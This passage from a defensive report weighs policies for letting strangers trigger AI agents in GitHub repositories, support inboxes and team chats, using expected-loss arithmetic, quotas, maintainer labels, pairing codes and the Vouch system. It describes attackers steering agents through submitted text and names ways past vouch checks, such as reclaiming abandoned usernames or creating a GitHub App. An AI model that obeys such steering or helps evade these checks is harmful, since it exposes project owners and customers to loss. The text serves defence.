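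The tries may not be independent. When Isbarov and colleagues repeated an attack on GitHub, the outcome was the same every time, so sending identical text 60 times might achieve little more than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each failure could have a better chance than independent tries would give. A more resistant model helps in either case. If the chance per try were 0.09%, 60 independent tries would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

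Tighter run-time limits are a more dependable way to make an open trigger affordable, because they reduce L however many times the attacker tries. In another invented example, an agent with a shell could cause a $50,000 loss, while one that can only add labels could cause $20 of cleanup. In the week with 60 attacks, the first agent would lose about $47,500 on average, and the second would gain about $133. The second would still gain about $83 if the limits made it less useful and each honest request was worth only $1.50.

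### Policies between open and closed

Several policies give strangers some service without giving them access to a powerful agent.

| Policy | What an honest stranger gets | Decisions for the owner | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weak agent, closed strong agent | A quick first reply | None for the weak agent | Steer the weak agent within its limits |
| Maintainer's label | A run after someone has looked | One per request | Write a request that looks harmless |
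| Quota | A quick reply, up to the limit | None | Try slowly or use many accounts |
| Pairing code | Access after one approval | One per person | Talk the owner into approving them |
| Vouching | Access after one endorsement | One per person | Earn a vouch or take over a trusted account |

**Two agents.** GitHub's guide to automated maintenance recommends the first policy. An agent called Repo Assist sorts every new issue and pull request, but it can only take limited actions such as adding labels and posting comments. Agents that change code read only trusted content. This division would suit many projects, since most agents don't need to write code. Ogenrwot and colleagues inferred the purpose of each workflow in their dataset and classified 34% as triage and 6% as implementation.

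GitHub describes Repo Assist as a gate that the code-changing agents depend on. A person should still add the label that starts a code-changing agent, so that an outsider who steers Repo Assist can't start one. GitHub sets Repo Assist's content filter to `unapproved`, so an owner who wants it to answer every stranger has to lower the filter to `none`. The owner should do this only if Repo Assist can do very little.

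**Quotas.** Limiting each person's runs slows repeated attack attempts. In an example from GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, each person gets five runs an hour, so 60 attempts from one account would take about half a day. At the strictest setting, one run every three hours, they would take more than a week. Few honest people report bugs often enough to reach even that limit. A quota also limits spending and gives the maintainers time to notice an attack.

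By default, GitHub also limits a workflow to assigning work to one other agent. Without that limit, a single request could start three agents, and each of those could start three more.

Vouch is a system that the developer Mitchell Hashimoto created to deal with worthless AI-generated pull requests (Willison, 2026). A project keeps a list of people its members have vouched for and can automatically close issues and pull requests from everyone else. Members can also "denounce" someone to block them. According to the project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), the system is experimental, and Hashimoto's terminal project, Ghostty, uses it.

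Vouch controls who may contribute, but one of its components checks a user after any kind of event and stops the job if nobody has vouched for them. An owner could run that check before an agent starts. For regular contributors, this would take much less work than labels, because someone who makes 20 requests needs only one vouch instead of 20 labels.

The saving comes from trusting everything the person sends afterwards. One practitioner in Afroz and colleagues' study warned that some people build realistic GitHub profiles to attack the software supply chain. Projects can also accept each other's lists so that newcomers don't have to start again, but one project's mistake can then spread to others.

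Vouch also has some of the weaknesses that researchers found in other identity checks. It lists people by username, so someone who registers a name that a vouched person has given up might inherit the vouch. Its checks on issues and pull requests let bots through, and if that includes any GitHub App, an outsider could get past them by creating one. By default, people with GitHub's triage role can vouch for others, even though they lack the write access that Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions require.

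Robles and German object that people tend to vouch for people like themselves, so the next generation of maintainers may resemble the current one. Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners offers some support for judging the request instead of the person. When newcomers submitted AI-written code, respondents cared more about how the newcomers took part in the review than about their profile reputation. A maintainer's label fits that preference better, though it takes more of the maintainer's time.

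### Choosing for a repository, an inbox and a team chat

In a public repository, the owner can let any GitHub user start a triage agent that has no secrets, reads only that repository and picks labels from a fixed list. A quota keeps the cost down. A separate agent that writes code starts only when a maintainer adds a label that the triage agent can't add. The maintainer then has to approve only the issues worth fixing, which should be few enough to read properly.

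Reviewing strangers' code is the most common job in Ogenrwot and colleagues' dataset (38% of workflows), but it is harder to fit into this scheme. An attacker can mislead the agent even if it has no tools, so removing tools doesn't make the possible loss, L, small. That loss depends on what the maintainers do with the review. If they read the code themselves, an open trigger may be acceptable. If they rely on the agent to find security flaws, they should start each review by applying a label or limit reviews to people they have vouched for. In either case, the agent's verdict should not count as the approval needed to merge.

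Vouching and pairing make little sense for a **support inbox**, because the company wants to hear from people it doesn't know. If the agent answers only from published pages, the company can let anyone trigger it, because the worst outcome is probably a wrong or embarrassing reply. If the agent could search every customer's records, one successful attack by email could easily cost more than the $3,360 in the example.

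A quota for each sender is weaker than on GitHub because new email addresses are easy to create. The company can add a daily limit for the whole inbox and pass anything over it to staff. A flood of email would then delay honest customers but not run up an unlimited bill. Customers who need a refund log in and use a different agent. Staff can approve the largest refunds, but asking them to approve every reply would use up the time the agent was meant to save and make them less likely to notice a bad reply.

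A **team chat agent** loses very little usefulness with a closed trigger. Strangers have no honest reason to use it, so *b* is close to zero for them and letting them in is never justified under the formula. OpenClaw's pairing codes suit this case because a team of 12 needs only 12 approvals and the owner knows everyone involved. A contractor who needs answers about one project can have a separate agent that reads only that project's files.

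The harder choice is how much each colleague may ask the agent to do. Separate sessions and tool limits for each sender are enough for routine requests. For the few actions that need a person's agreement, such as deleting shared files, the agent should ask once for approval of its whole plan, because Anthropic's figures suggest that people are much more willing to reject a plan than one command in a long series.
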